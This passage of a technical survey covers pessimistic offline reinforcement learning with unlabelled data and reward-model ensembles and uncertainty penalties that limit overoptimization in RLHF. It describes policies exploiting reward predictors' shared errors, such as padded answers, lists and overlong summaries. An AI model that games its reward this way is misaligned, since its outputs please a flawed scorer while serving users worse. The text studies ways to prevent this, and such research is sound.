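Yu and colleagues prove a bound that captures the trade-off between this bias and the benefit of more data. The sampling error grows with the square of the horizon, while the reward bias grows linearly, so a large unlabelled dataset can help in a long task despite its wrong labels. This is a weaker kind of guarantee than that of PDS because it compares the learned policy with the average behaviour in the combined data, not with the best policy. They also point out that labels of zero never overestimate a step's reward, whereas a trained predictor can.

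Good unlabelled data can help even when every label on it is wrong, because a conservative offline algorithm stays close to the behaviour in its data. Yu and colleagues tested this on the Meta-World benchmark with a simulated robot arm that opens and closes a door and a drawer. For each of the four tasks, they used data from the other three as unlabelled data. They varied how much of this data succeeded at the target task, and labelled all of it as failure. The arm's average success rate was 21% when 5% of the unlabelled data was successful, 54% when 50% was, and 57% when 90% was.

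### Scores with minimum rewards

Their most systematic test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 10,000 labelled and one million unlabelled steps. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy. Scores are averages over ten random seeds, on the usual scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Minimum reward | Minimum reward, reweighted | True rewards throughout |
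|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expert | random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| expert | medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| medium | random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| medium | expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| random | medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| random | expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, zero-reward labels lowered the score from 28.7 to 9.9. The random data had no good behaviour to copy, and the medium data already covered a fair range of states. With expert labelled data and medium unlabelled data, the score also fell, but true rewards did no better, so the zero-reward labels did not cause the drop. Reweighting fixes both cases by giving more weight to unlabelled steps whose conservatively estimated long-term value is high compared with that of the labelled steps.

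UDS had its largest advantage over reward prediction in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze. The robot is rewarded only at the goal, so zero is the right label for almost every step. With 10,000 labelled expert steps, UDS scored 82.7 in the medium maze, compared with 17.2 for labelled data alone, 0.0 for a reward predictor and 83.1 with true rewards. On Meta-World, average success was 56% for UDS, 41% for a reward predictor and 33% for labelled data alone.

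The result was reversed on one of the four Meta-World tasks, closing a door. The door starts out closed in the other tasks, so 99% of the borrowed data counted as success. UDS labelled all of it as failure and reached a 12% success rate, while the reward predictor reached 99%.

### Scores with penalized predictions

Hu and colleagues repeated the Hopper comparison and added Walker2d, a two-legged robot, with 50,000 labelled steps in each case. All methods used IQL, and the scores are averages over five seeds.

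| Robot | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Minimum reward | Prediction, no penalty | PDS | True rewards throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | medium | medium, 600,000 | 56.6 | 68.5 | 75.9 | 68.2 |
| Hopper | expert | random, 100,000 | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper | random | expert, 100,000 | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker2d | medium | medium, 600,000 | 74.8 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
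| Walker2d | expert | random, 100,000 | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker2d | random | expert, 100,000 | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

PDS has the best score in four of these six rows, and unlike the two simpler methods, it never collapses. Unpenalized prediction fails when the unlabelled data are random, because the predictor was trained only on expert behaviour and overestimates the reward for unfamiliar behaviour. Assigning the minimum reward to unlabelled data fails when those data come from the expert.

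That second failure seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who scored 95.9 with random labelled and expert unlabelled data on the same robot. The two groups used different offline algorithms, but the amount of unlabelled data probably matters too. Yu and colleagues had 100 unlabelled steps per labelled step, while Hu and colleagues had two. When Yu and colleagues cut their expert data to one step per labelled step, their score dropped to 10.0. With so little expert data, the random steps are the only ones with positive rewards and make up a large part of the dataset, so training encourages the policy to imitate them.

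The size of PDS's advantage is less certain than it appears from the table. In several rows PDS beats training on the true rewards by a wide margin, and on Walker2d with random labels even unpenalized prediction does so (95.3 against 15.8). More accurate reward estimates cannot explain scores higher than those from the true rewards, so something else in the training must contribute. The paper's appendix also gives different PDS scores for the same settings, with 77.6 instead of 39.5 on Walker2d with expert labels and 61.5 instead of 42.7 on Hopper. A reward predictor trained for two passes through the data scored 39.6 on that Walker2d task, so PDS has a clear advantage over it only if the appendix score is used.

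In a multi-task AntMaze test with four dataset variants, PDS scored well above reweighted UDS on one (53.2 against 33.3), well below it on another (29.2 against 37.2) and within two points of it on the other two. On Meta-World, PDS averaged 119, unpenalized reward prediction 106 and UDS 57. UDS scored zero on the door-closing task, which it had also failed in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

### Good episodes that nobody labelled

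A policy trained on a pessimistic reward misses good behaviour that appears only in unlabelled episodes and looks unlike the labelled ones. For example, a delivery robot's labelled episodes might all take the left corridor, while some unlabelled episodes take a shorter route on the right. The predictors have no labels from the right corridor, so their predictions there disagree. The penalty for disagreement pushes those rewards toward zero, and the policy keeps to the left. More unlabelled trips through the right corridor would help the algorithm learn how to drive there, but they would add no information about whether that route is better.

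The theorem has the same limitation. Its second term contains $C_0$, which measures how well the *labelled* data cover the best policy, and the term grows without bound as $C_0$ approaches zero.

The loss is not inevitable. In the rows with random labels and expert unlabelled data, PDS recovered near-expert walking even though only clumsy movement was labelled. The reward in these tasks depends mostly on forward speed, which a predictor can extrapolate from slow motion to fast. If it predicts higher rewards for the expert data, the automatic rule also sets $k$ to zero. But if the predictor gave low rewards to a good dataset, the rule would lower them further by increasing the penalty.

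### Later work with sparse labels

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis of Hu and colleagues beyond linear rewards and transitions. In *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove the penalty on long-term values, penalize only the reward, and then run a standard algorithm. They were motivated by an implanted brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease, which records neural signals every second but receives a score for slowness of movement only every 120 seconds. The device has little computing power, and penalizing long-term values requires a new uncertainty estimate at every iteration. Without this penalty, the labelled and unlabelled data together must cover the states and actions of every policy, though the labelled data still need to cover only those of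 the best policy.

They also use unlabelled data to make the reward estimate more certain, which Hu and colleagues had ruled out in their setting. A flexible model, such as a random forest, first learns to predict rewards from the labelled steps. One linear regression then fits the forest's predictions on the plentiful unlabelled steps, and another fits the forest's errors on the labelled steps. The sum of the two regressions is the reward estimate. If the forest is accurate, its errors vary less than the raw rewards, so the estimate has a smaller standard error. This is compatible with the result of Hu and colleagues because they assume that the reward is exactly linear in the features. In that case the condition for the improvement fails, since there is no systematic misfit for the forest to correct.

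A different remedy is to choose the labels better. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) studies which states to label under a fixed budget and then trains with UDS. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, build on PDS instead. They split its loss into a part that depends only on the recorded transitions and a part equal to

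$$\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\sigma(s,a)^2\big]},$$

where $\sigma$ is the square root in the reward penalty and the average runs over the states and actions that the best policy $\pi^*$ visits. Labels elsewhere help only if they reduce uncertainty there, so labelling the most uncertain step can waste the budget on a state that no good policy would enter.

Since nobody knows the best policy in advance, their method, SURE, favours labelling uncertain steps from which the robot can reach states whose current estimated value is high. After each new label, it refits the pessimistic reward and the policy. Zhang and colleagues report that a few labels give nearly the same performance as full labelling, across several domains and offline algorithms. But the value estimates still come from a pessimistic reward. In the delivery example, the right corridor would start with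 a low estimated value unless it led to a place already known to be good, so SURE could be slow to select steps there for labelling.

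## Penalising ensemble disagreement in language-model training

Hu and colleagues could train ten reward predictors because their robots' predictors were small. In language-model training, each predictor is a language model, so an ensemble takes much more compute, but ensembles are still the most common source of uncertainty estimates. Two groups tested whether ensembles prevent overoptimization. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that penalizing disagreement between the predictors practically eliminated overoptimization. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced it but missed some errors because every predictor made them.

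### Three ways to combine the scores

An ensemble of $m$ predictors gives each response $m$ scores, $r_1$ to $r_m$, but the training algorithm needs a single number. Coste and colleagues compared three rules:

$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \text{worst-case: } \min_i r_i, \qquad \text{variance-penalized: } \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

The mean ignores disagreement, so one predictor that badly overrates a response can raise its reward. Worst-case aggregation uses the lowest score, which prevents this as long as at least one predictor does not overrate the response. It also has no coefficient to tune. With five predictors and normally distributed scores, the lowest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so worst-case aggregation works roughly like a lower confidence bound whose $k$ depends on the size of the ensemble.

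Doubling the disagreement quadruples the variance penalty but only doubles a penalty proportional to the standard deviation. If every score doubles, the variance penalty's coefficient $\lambda$ must halve to keep the same ranking of responses. Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules as limits or approximations of one formula, which also suggests a value for $\lambda$.

The following invented scores show how the rules differ, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

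| Response | True reward | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer | 1.0 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Off-topic answer | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 4.5 | 1.10 | 0.10 | -0.35 |
| Padded answer | 0.2 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

If only the first two responses are available, the mean selects the off-topic answer and both penalized rules select the correct one. If the third is also available, all three rules select the padded answer.

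These rules make sense only if the predictors share a zero point, which comparisons alone do not determine. If one predictor scores every response far lower than the others do, worst-case aggregation always uses that predictor's score, and the ensemble is no better than a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two compared responses' scores toward zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, calls this centring a crucial step that developers often overlook.

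### An experiment with simulated labels

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, as the gold reward. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled which was better. The researchers ran the experiment both with these labels unchanged and with 25% of them flipped to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

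They then trained five reward predictors on the same labels. All five started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. Most of the main results use predictors with only 44 million parameters.

The simplest way to optimize against a predictor is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and the predictor selects the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the original model is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 8.4 for the largest $n$ in the experiment, 12,500.

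With clean labels, the ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average for single predictors. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75% (70% in the paper's abstract). Averaging the predictors' rewards still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, but the two penalized rules did not.

Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in reward, because the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary. With noisy labels, the variance-penalized ensemble's choice had a higher gold reward than a single predictor's choice on 58.2% of prompts. The figure was 58.3% for worst-case aggregation and 57.8% for the ensemble mean. Most of the advantage therefore came from averaging, which reduces the effect of individual predictors' errors even without a penalty for disagreement.

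The penalty mattered more under proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used for RLHF. Best-of-$n$ can only choose among responses the original model writes. PPO changes the model's weights, so it can reach responses the original model would almost never produce. The table shows how often the final policies beat those trained on a single predictor, with noisy labels.

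| Size of each predictor | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance-penalized | PPO, mean | PPO, variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

With the smallest predictors, PPO gained almost nothing from averaging alone.

Without a KL penalty, worst-case aggregation and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization under PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single predictor and noisy labels, preventing overoptimization through the KL penalty alone required a coefficient of 0.2, and the final gold reward was much lower. A disagreement penalty can leave the policy more room to improve because it applies only to responses on which the predictors differ, whereas a KL penalty applies to every departure from the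 reference policy, including improvements.

The measurements of disagreement support this explanation. With clean labels, the variance between predictors nearly tripled during training on the mean reward, but rose only slightly under the variance penalty. With noisy labels, it started much higher, then grew by a factor of about 2.5 under the mean reward and by about 20% under a penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$. The higher starting point is expected. A yes-or-no label that is wrong a quarter of the time carries at most 0.19 bits of information instead of 1, so the same number of comparisons leaves more epistemic uncertainty.

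Most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked. Going from three predictors to four made a noticeable difference, but adding a fifth made little. When Coste and colleagues extended PPO from 3,000 steps to 10,000 with the small KL penalty, the ensembles' gold reward stayed close to its best level. They left open whether ensembles help as much when people keep labelling new responses over repeated rounds.

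The sample answers show that a model with a higher gold reward can still get facts wrong. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the model trained with PPO on a single predictor named the right one but then repeated almost the same sentence about its being a major hub over and over. The variance-penalized model avoided the repetition but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. Predictors with 44 million parameters probably cannot detect such an error, so it is unlikely to make their scores diverge.

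### An experiment with human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their predictors on labels from existing datasets rather than on a gold model's choices. They used three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article. For the first two, the labels were people's preferences between responses.

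They also varied the pretraining. At each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they pretrained five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times for every task, giving 25 predictors per task and size. From these they built two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one, the members shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning seed, as in the earlier experiment. In the other, each member came from a different pretrained copy.

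The 25 predictors had similar accuracy on held-out labels. At the largest size, XL, accuracy on TL;DR averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The predictors differed more when scoring summaries that one of them had selected. When one XL predictor chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.88 on average, compared with 0.67 for summaries chosen at random. Predictors with the same pretraining scored those choices 2.63, and predictors with different pretraining scored them 2.35. About 11% of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared with a new fine-tuning seed, and about 24% with a new pretraining seed. An ensemble whose members share pretraining cannot detect the additional error revealed by changing the pretraining seed.

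The effect on final quality was smaller. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often a chosen summary scored higher than one from the supervised fine-tuned model. Choosing the best of 64 with a single XL predictor gave a win rate of 85.3%. The ensembles did better:

| Rule for combining scores | Members share pretraining | Members have different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
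| Mean minus one standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Worst case | 86.8% | 88.3% |

Giving the predictors different pretraining improved the result under every rule, but no penalized rule beat the mean. On the assistant task, subtracting a standard deviation lowered the win rate of the more diverse ensemble from 81.6% to 79.7%. Penalties did help slightly on TL;DR with the smallest predictors, where the same penalty raised the win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%. This fits the results of Coste and colleagues, who mostly used even smaller predictors.

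Models rather than people judged these responses. The win rates come from a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller predictors, so it may share their errors. Google's PaLM 2, a second judge that was not trained on those labels, also rated the ensembles above single predictors. During reinforcement learning, however, it detected more cases than the T5 model of stronger optimization making the responses worse.

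The reinforcement learning results conflicted most clearly with the earlier experiment. The table shows the larger T5 model's average score on the assistant task after PPO with the smallest predictors.

| KL coefficient | Single predictor | Shared pretraining, mean | Shared pretraining, minus one s.d. | Different pretraining, mean | Different pretraining, minus one s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
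| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | -0.35 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

Weakening the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the score in every column. At 0.025, the disagreement penalty raised the score by 0.20 when the ensemble members shared their pretraining. Using members with different pretraining raised it by 1.18 without the disagreement penalty, and adding that penalty then lowered the score. With the 3-billion-parameter predictors, the score did not decline for either kind of ensemble at 0.025.

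Several differences could explain why the two groups disagree. The gold model's labels contain only that model's preferences and random flips, and random flips do not give the predictors a shared bias towards, say, long answers. Human labels can contain patterns that do. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy roughly to convergence, and they note that a shorter run can stop before the policy has found all the predictor's errors. The longer runs by Coste and colleagues partly answer this objection. However, subtracting one standard deviation is a mild penalty, and a larger multiple might have had more effect. The two experiments' KL coefficients are not directly comparable because their reward scales differ.

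### Errors that every predictor shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for changes in the responses themselves. They used the more diverse kind of ensemble, with 770-million-parameter members, and found the same habits in policies trained on the ensemble and on its members:

- On the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data were lists. After training on the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's responses were.
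- TL;DR summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they had in common with the original post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, but the policy went far beyond anything in the labelled data.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and included fewer numbers. A summary that says less has fewer chances to be wrong.

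A disagreement penalty cannot correct an error that all the predictors make. To see why, write predictor $i$'s score for a response as

$$r_i(a) = r(a) + s(a) + e_i(a),$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $s$ is an error that all predictors share and $e_i$ is predictor $i$'s own error. The spread of the scores depends only on the individual errors. The shared error moves every score by the same amount, so it raises the mean and the lowest score equally and leaves the variance unchanged. Adding more predictors with the same shared error averages out the individual errors and brings the ensemble closer to $r+s$. The guarantee for pessimistic selection assumed that every estimate is within $b(a)$ of the truth, and a shared error larger than $b(a)$ breaks that assumption. The padded answer in the earlier example has a shared error of 1.3, while its scores have a standard deviation of only 0.06.

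Summary length is one possible source of such an error. Suppose five predictors have all learned from the labels that longer summaries are slightly better. On average they add 0.5 points for every extra 100 characters, and this slope has a standard deviation of 0.05 across the predictors. Adding 200 characters then raises the mean score by 1.0 points and the standard deviation by only 0.1. Even after subtracting two standard deviations, the longer summary gains 0.8 points, and the reward keeps rising with length. A variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ grows with the square of the extra length, so it eventually reverses the trend, but only at 20,000 extra characters.

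The policy can thus move far from the labelled examples without the predictors disagreeing much. Eisenstein and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. They expect other methods that don't account for this distance to have the same weakness.

More labels would remove only some of these errors. If people like slightly longer summaries but dislike very long ones, comparisons that include very long summaries would correct the predictors, so the error reflects epistemic uncertainty that the ensemble fails to measure. But if labellers favour length regardless of content, more labels from the same people would reinforce the error, and we should not expect any estimate of epistemic uncertainty to reveal it.

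These training runs used the mean of the ensemble, so they do not directly show how a penalized reward would have performed. On the assistant task, only three of the five members, when used individually, produced policies that wrote lists in about half their responses. If the other two rewarded lists less, worst-case aggregation might have limited the use of lists. It would have been less likely to limit summary length, which grew substantially with both the ensemble and its individual members.

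### Cheaper and more varied ensembles

Most developers cannot afford to pretrain a separate language model for each ensemble member. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is much cheaper. It keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a correction $BA$. The matrix $A$ has few rows and $B$ has few columns, so each extra member adds few parameters.

Such members tend to be too similar. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, therefore add a term to the training loss that pushes the members' weights apart. They call the whole method UP-RLHF. It stacks the $A$ matrices of all members into one large matrix and increases the ratio

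$$\frac{\text{sum of the singular values}}{\sqrt{\text{sum of the squared singular values}}}.$$

The ratio is small when the rows point in similar directions. For two members with one row of length 1 each, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are perpendicular.

During reinforcement learning, the method gives a response the reward

$$\bar r(a) - k\big(u(a)-\bar u\big),$$

where $u(a)$ is the standard deviation of the members' scores and $\bar u$ is its average over the responses seen so far. Responses with below-average uncertainty thus receive a small bonus. UP-RLHF also keeps a KL penalty, but Zhai and colleagues argue that this penalty is weak for some poor responses. The cost of a sampled response is proportional to $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is negative if the policy gives that response a lower probability than the reference policy does.

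They tested the method on TL;DR summarization with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and on the assistant task with Llama2-7B as both policy and reward predictor. On TL;DR, the uncertainty of an ordinary LoRA ensemble rose quickly at first and then hardly distinguished good responses from overoptimized ones. With the diversity term, uncertainty rose gradually throughout training. The gold reward still fell when the policy optimized the mean of the diverse ensemble, so diversity alone did not prevent overoptimization. Adding the penalty eliminated the decline in runs with four random seeds.

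This comparison isolates the effect of the penalty better than the one with standard RLHF. UP-RLHF reached a higher gold reward than standard RLHF in both tasks, including with the 7-billion-parameter model, but standard RLHF used a single predictor, so some of the gain may come from averaging several predictors. The gold model for the assistant task was also trained partly on the same preference dataset as the predictors, so the test might miss errors that it shares with them. Pushing the ensemble members' weights apart does not remove the main sources of shared error, because all the members use the same pretrained model and labels. Zhai and colleagues add that the penalty may be too conservative for good responses that differ only slightly from the training data.

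Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared smaller ensemble designs on Llama-7B, with three members each. Three separate predictors need about 21 billion parameters. A linear-layer ensemble shares one language model and gives each member its own output layer, which adds almost nothing to the original 7 billion. A LoRA ensemble adds a small adapter per member, but it worked well only after the shared model had been fully fine-tuned to predict rewards.

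With GPT-4 as the judge, all the ensembles outperformed a single predictor. For best-of-$n$, the LoRA ensemble did as well as three separate predictors. Under PPO, where three separate predictors were too large to load, the LoRA ensemble did better than the linear-layer ensemble. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 and the linear-layer ensemble 4.20, a difference of about one standard error. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean worked about as well as using the mean alone, as it had for Eisenstein and colleagues. Much of the benefit of ensembles thus comes from averaging, and the penalty helps most when the predictors are small or noisy and the optimization is strong.

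### Bayesian output layers and larger models

A Bayesian last layer needs only one reward predictor. Developers fit the output weights as usual and then approximate the range of plausible weights by a normal distribution centred on the fitted values, a technique called the Laplace approximation. If $z$ is the vector of features that the language model computes for a response, the uncertainty of its reward is

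$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

The matrix $H$ summarizes the feature differences in the labelled comparisons, so this quantity is essentially the width from pessimistic maximum likelihood without a baseline. It includes uncertainty about features that all responses share. Unlike the spread of an ensemble with different seeds, it grows directly with distance in any direction that the comparisons covered poorly. Errors in the features still affect it.

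*RewardUQ* compares this method with ensembles of small output networks, ensembles of LoRA adapters, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to produce varying scores. The models range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but the LoRA and dropout methods are tested only up to 4 billion because they are computationally demanding. A prediction counts as confident when the confidence intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones.

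The Bayesian layer had the highest score in most settings, but an ensemble of output networks beat it when both were trained on one of the three preference datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more. Methods that keep the language model's features fixed did much better when the model had already been fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. They did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout when they started from an ordinary pretrained model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. The paper deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning, so its ranking does not show which estimate would best prevent overoptimization.

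Other recent work uses the Bayesian layer for different purposes. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds it to an already trained reward predictor and uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons people should label. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates the smallest change to the output weights that would bring an above-average response down to the average score. If the response exceeds the average score by $A$ and its features differ from the average features by a vector of length $d$, this change is $A/d$. This treats every direction of the weights as equally uncertain, whereas the Laplace approximation estimates from the labelled data which directions are less certain.

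Probabilistic reward models also predict a variance for each score. This variance mostly measures noise in the labels, so subtracting it would penalize responses that people still disagree about after thousands of labels. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a design by Lou and colleagues that adds an ensemble to capture epistemic uncertainty as well. According to the paper, this design improved both the reward model's accuracy and the language models trained with it. The paper also says that a Laplace approximation over LoRA adapters reduced overoptimization in best-of-$n$ sampling.

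### Penalising unfamiliar responses

An alternative method penalizes a response for being unlike familiar ones, whether or not the predictors disagree about it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far a response's features lie from those of the supervised fine-tuned model's responses. An extremely long summary could receive a large penalty under such a rule even if five predictors gave it the same high score.

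Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a penalty of this kind on best-of-$n$ sampling. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the language model. The network is inaccurate on responses unlike those in its training data, so they subtracted a multiple of its squared error from the reward. The method needs no ensemble or additional human labels.

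The experiments used a language model with 3 billion parameters and counted an answer as good only if it was correct. The penalty network trained only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows how often the answer selected from 512 candidates was correct.

| Benchmark | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
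| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the reward model's accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell as the number of candidates increased, whereas the combined rule reached 82.6% and lost little of that accuracy. Predicting the reward model's features was important. A version that predicted the output of a random network instead never exceeded 75% with 512 candidates.

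The middle column shows that choosing the most typical answer without the reward model worked better on two of the three benchmarks than combining typicality with the reward. Much of the improvement may therefore reflect how unreliable this reward model became with 512 candidates. Problems with a single correct answer also suit the method, because correct solutions may resemble one another. An excellent response to an open-ended request may be unlike anything the model usually writes, and the penalty would count against it.

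## Pessimism about the whole policy instead of each response

The language-model penalties described so far lower each response's reward by that response's uncertainty. Pessimistic maximum likelihood instead finds the single set of reward weights under which a policy does worst on average. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) similarly defines pessimism as choosing the policy with the best worst-case guarantee on its expected return. Both kinds of pessimism reduce overestimation but increase underestimation. The increase is smaller with one worst case for the whole policy, because the algorithm no longer assumes the worst about every response at once.

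### Two responses with opposite risks

Suppose response A to a prompt is formal, response B is casual, and they are otherwise equally good. We can't tell from the labels which style people prefer. A's reward is $1+w$ and B's is $1-w$, where $w$ could be anything from -0.5 to 0.5. A third response, C, has a well-established reward of 0.8.

| Policy | Reward if people prefer casual (w = -0.5) | Reward if people prefer formal (w = 0.5) | Worst case |
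|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B equally often | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A penalty on each response lowers A and B to 0.5 each, so the algorithm selects C. But A and B cannot both be worth 0.5, because A is worth 0.5 only if people prefer casual answers, and then B is worth 1.5. A policy that uses A and B equally often earns 1.0 on average whatever people prefer, yet its value under the per-response penalty is only 0.5.

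Language models rarely need to mix responses to one prompt to benefit from pessimism about the whole policy, because a policy's value is an average over thousands of prompts, and errors in different directions partly cancel in that average. But the guarantee covers only the average. If people prefer formal answers, a user who receives B still gets an answer worth 0.5. A per-response penalty is more cautious, which may be justified where a single bad response could do serious harm.

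### Adversarial policy optimization

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, brought policy-level pessimism to language-model training. Their method, AdvPO, needs only one reward predictor. It treats the features $\phi(x,a)$ from the predictor's last layer as fixed, and the weights $\theta$ that turn them into a reward as uncertain. They argue that pretraining produces features that generalize widely, while the weights depend entirely on the preference data. The uncertainty of one response is $k\sqrt{\phi^\top M^{-1}\phi}$, the width that Jin and colleagues used, with $M$ computed from all the labelled responses, preferred and rejected. Developers can invert $M$ once before training, so assessing each new response takes little computation. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide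 network and leaves a constant error that the formula omits.

This $M$ differs from the matrix in pessimistic maximum likelihood, which sums over feature *differences* between compared responses. If the two responses in every pair had the same length, the comparisons would give no information about the value of length. AdvPO would still count length as well covered and could underestimate the uncertainty about its value.

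The estimate was nevertheless useful as a warning in a simulation, where it rose as the predicted reward diverged from the reward given by a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The gold model labelled the comparisons, with 30% of the pairs mislabelled at random, and PPO then optimized a 7-billion-parameter predictor without a KL penalty. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter predictors tracked the gap between predicted and gold reward less closely, especially on the TL;DR summarization task, and using five predictors did not fix this.

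To optimize the policy, AdvPO compares its responses with a set of reference responses. Let $u$ be the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top M(\theta-\hat\theta)\,\le\, k^2} \; \theta^\top u \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The algebra used for pessimistic maximum likelihood also solves the inner minimization, which equals $\hat\theta^\top u - k\sqrt{u^\top M^{-1}u}$. For training, this amounts to giving each response the reward

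$$\hat r(x,a) - k\,\frac{\phi(x,a)^\top M^{-1}u}{\sqrt{u^\top M^{-1}u}}.$$

The subtracted amount depends on what the rest of the policy does. A response that adds to the policy's overall drift in an uncertain direction has a large amount subtracted, while a response that offsets the drift gets a bonus instead. In the example, a policy that chose A 70% of the time would lean formal, so its worst case would be $w=-0.5$. At that value, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 1.5, so training would shift the policy toward B until the two styles balanced.

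When reference responses are used, the penalty is zero if the policy's average features match those of the references, and it grows as the policy moves away in poorly covered directions. Without references, the policy could reduce the penalty by moving its average features toward zero, which need not correspond to any sensible behaviour. Zhang and colleagues argue that the references prevent excessive pessimism as long as their average true reward is positive. That condition is hard to interpret because comparisons do not fix the zero point of the reward. Zhang and colleagues used responses that people had preferred as references in their experiments, but suggest that outputs of the supervised fine-tuned model could also be used.

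### Why the penalty is smaller

Here $\|v\|$ means $\sqrt{v^\top M^{-1}v}$, and $d$ is the feature vector of one response minus that of its reference. AdvPO's penalty is $k\,\|\mathbb{E}[d]\|$, while the average of the per-response penalties is $k\,\mathbb{E}\|d\|$. The average of several vectors is never longer than the average of their lengths, so AdvPO's penalty is never larger than the average per-response penalty.

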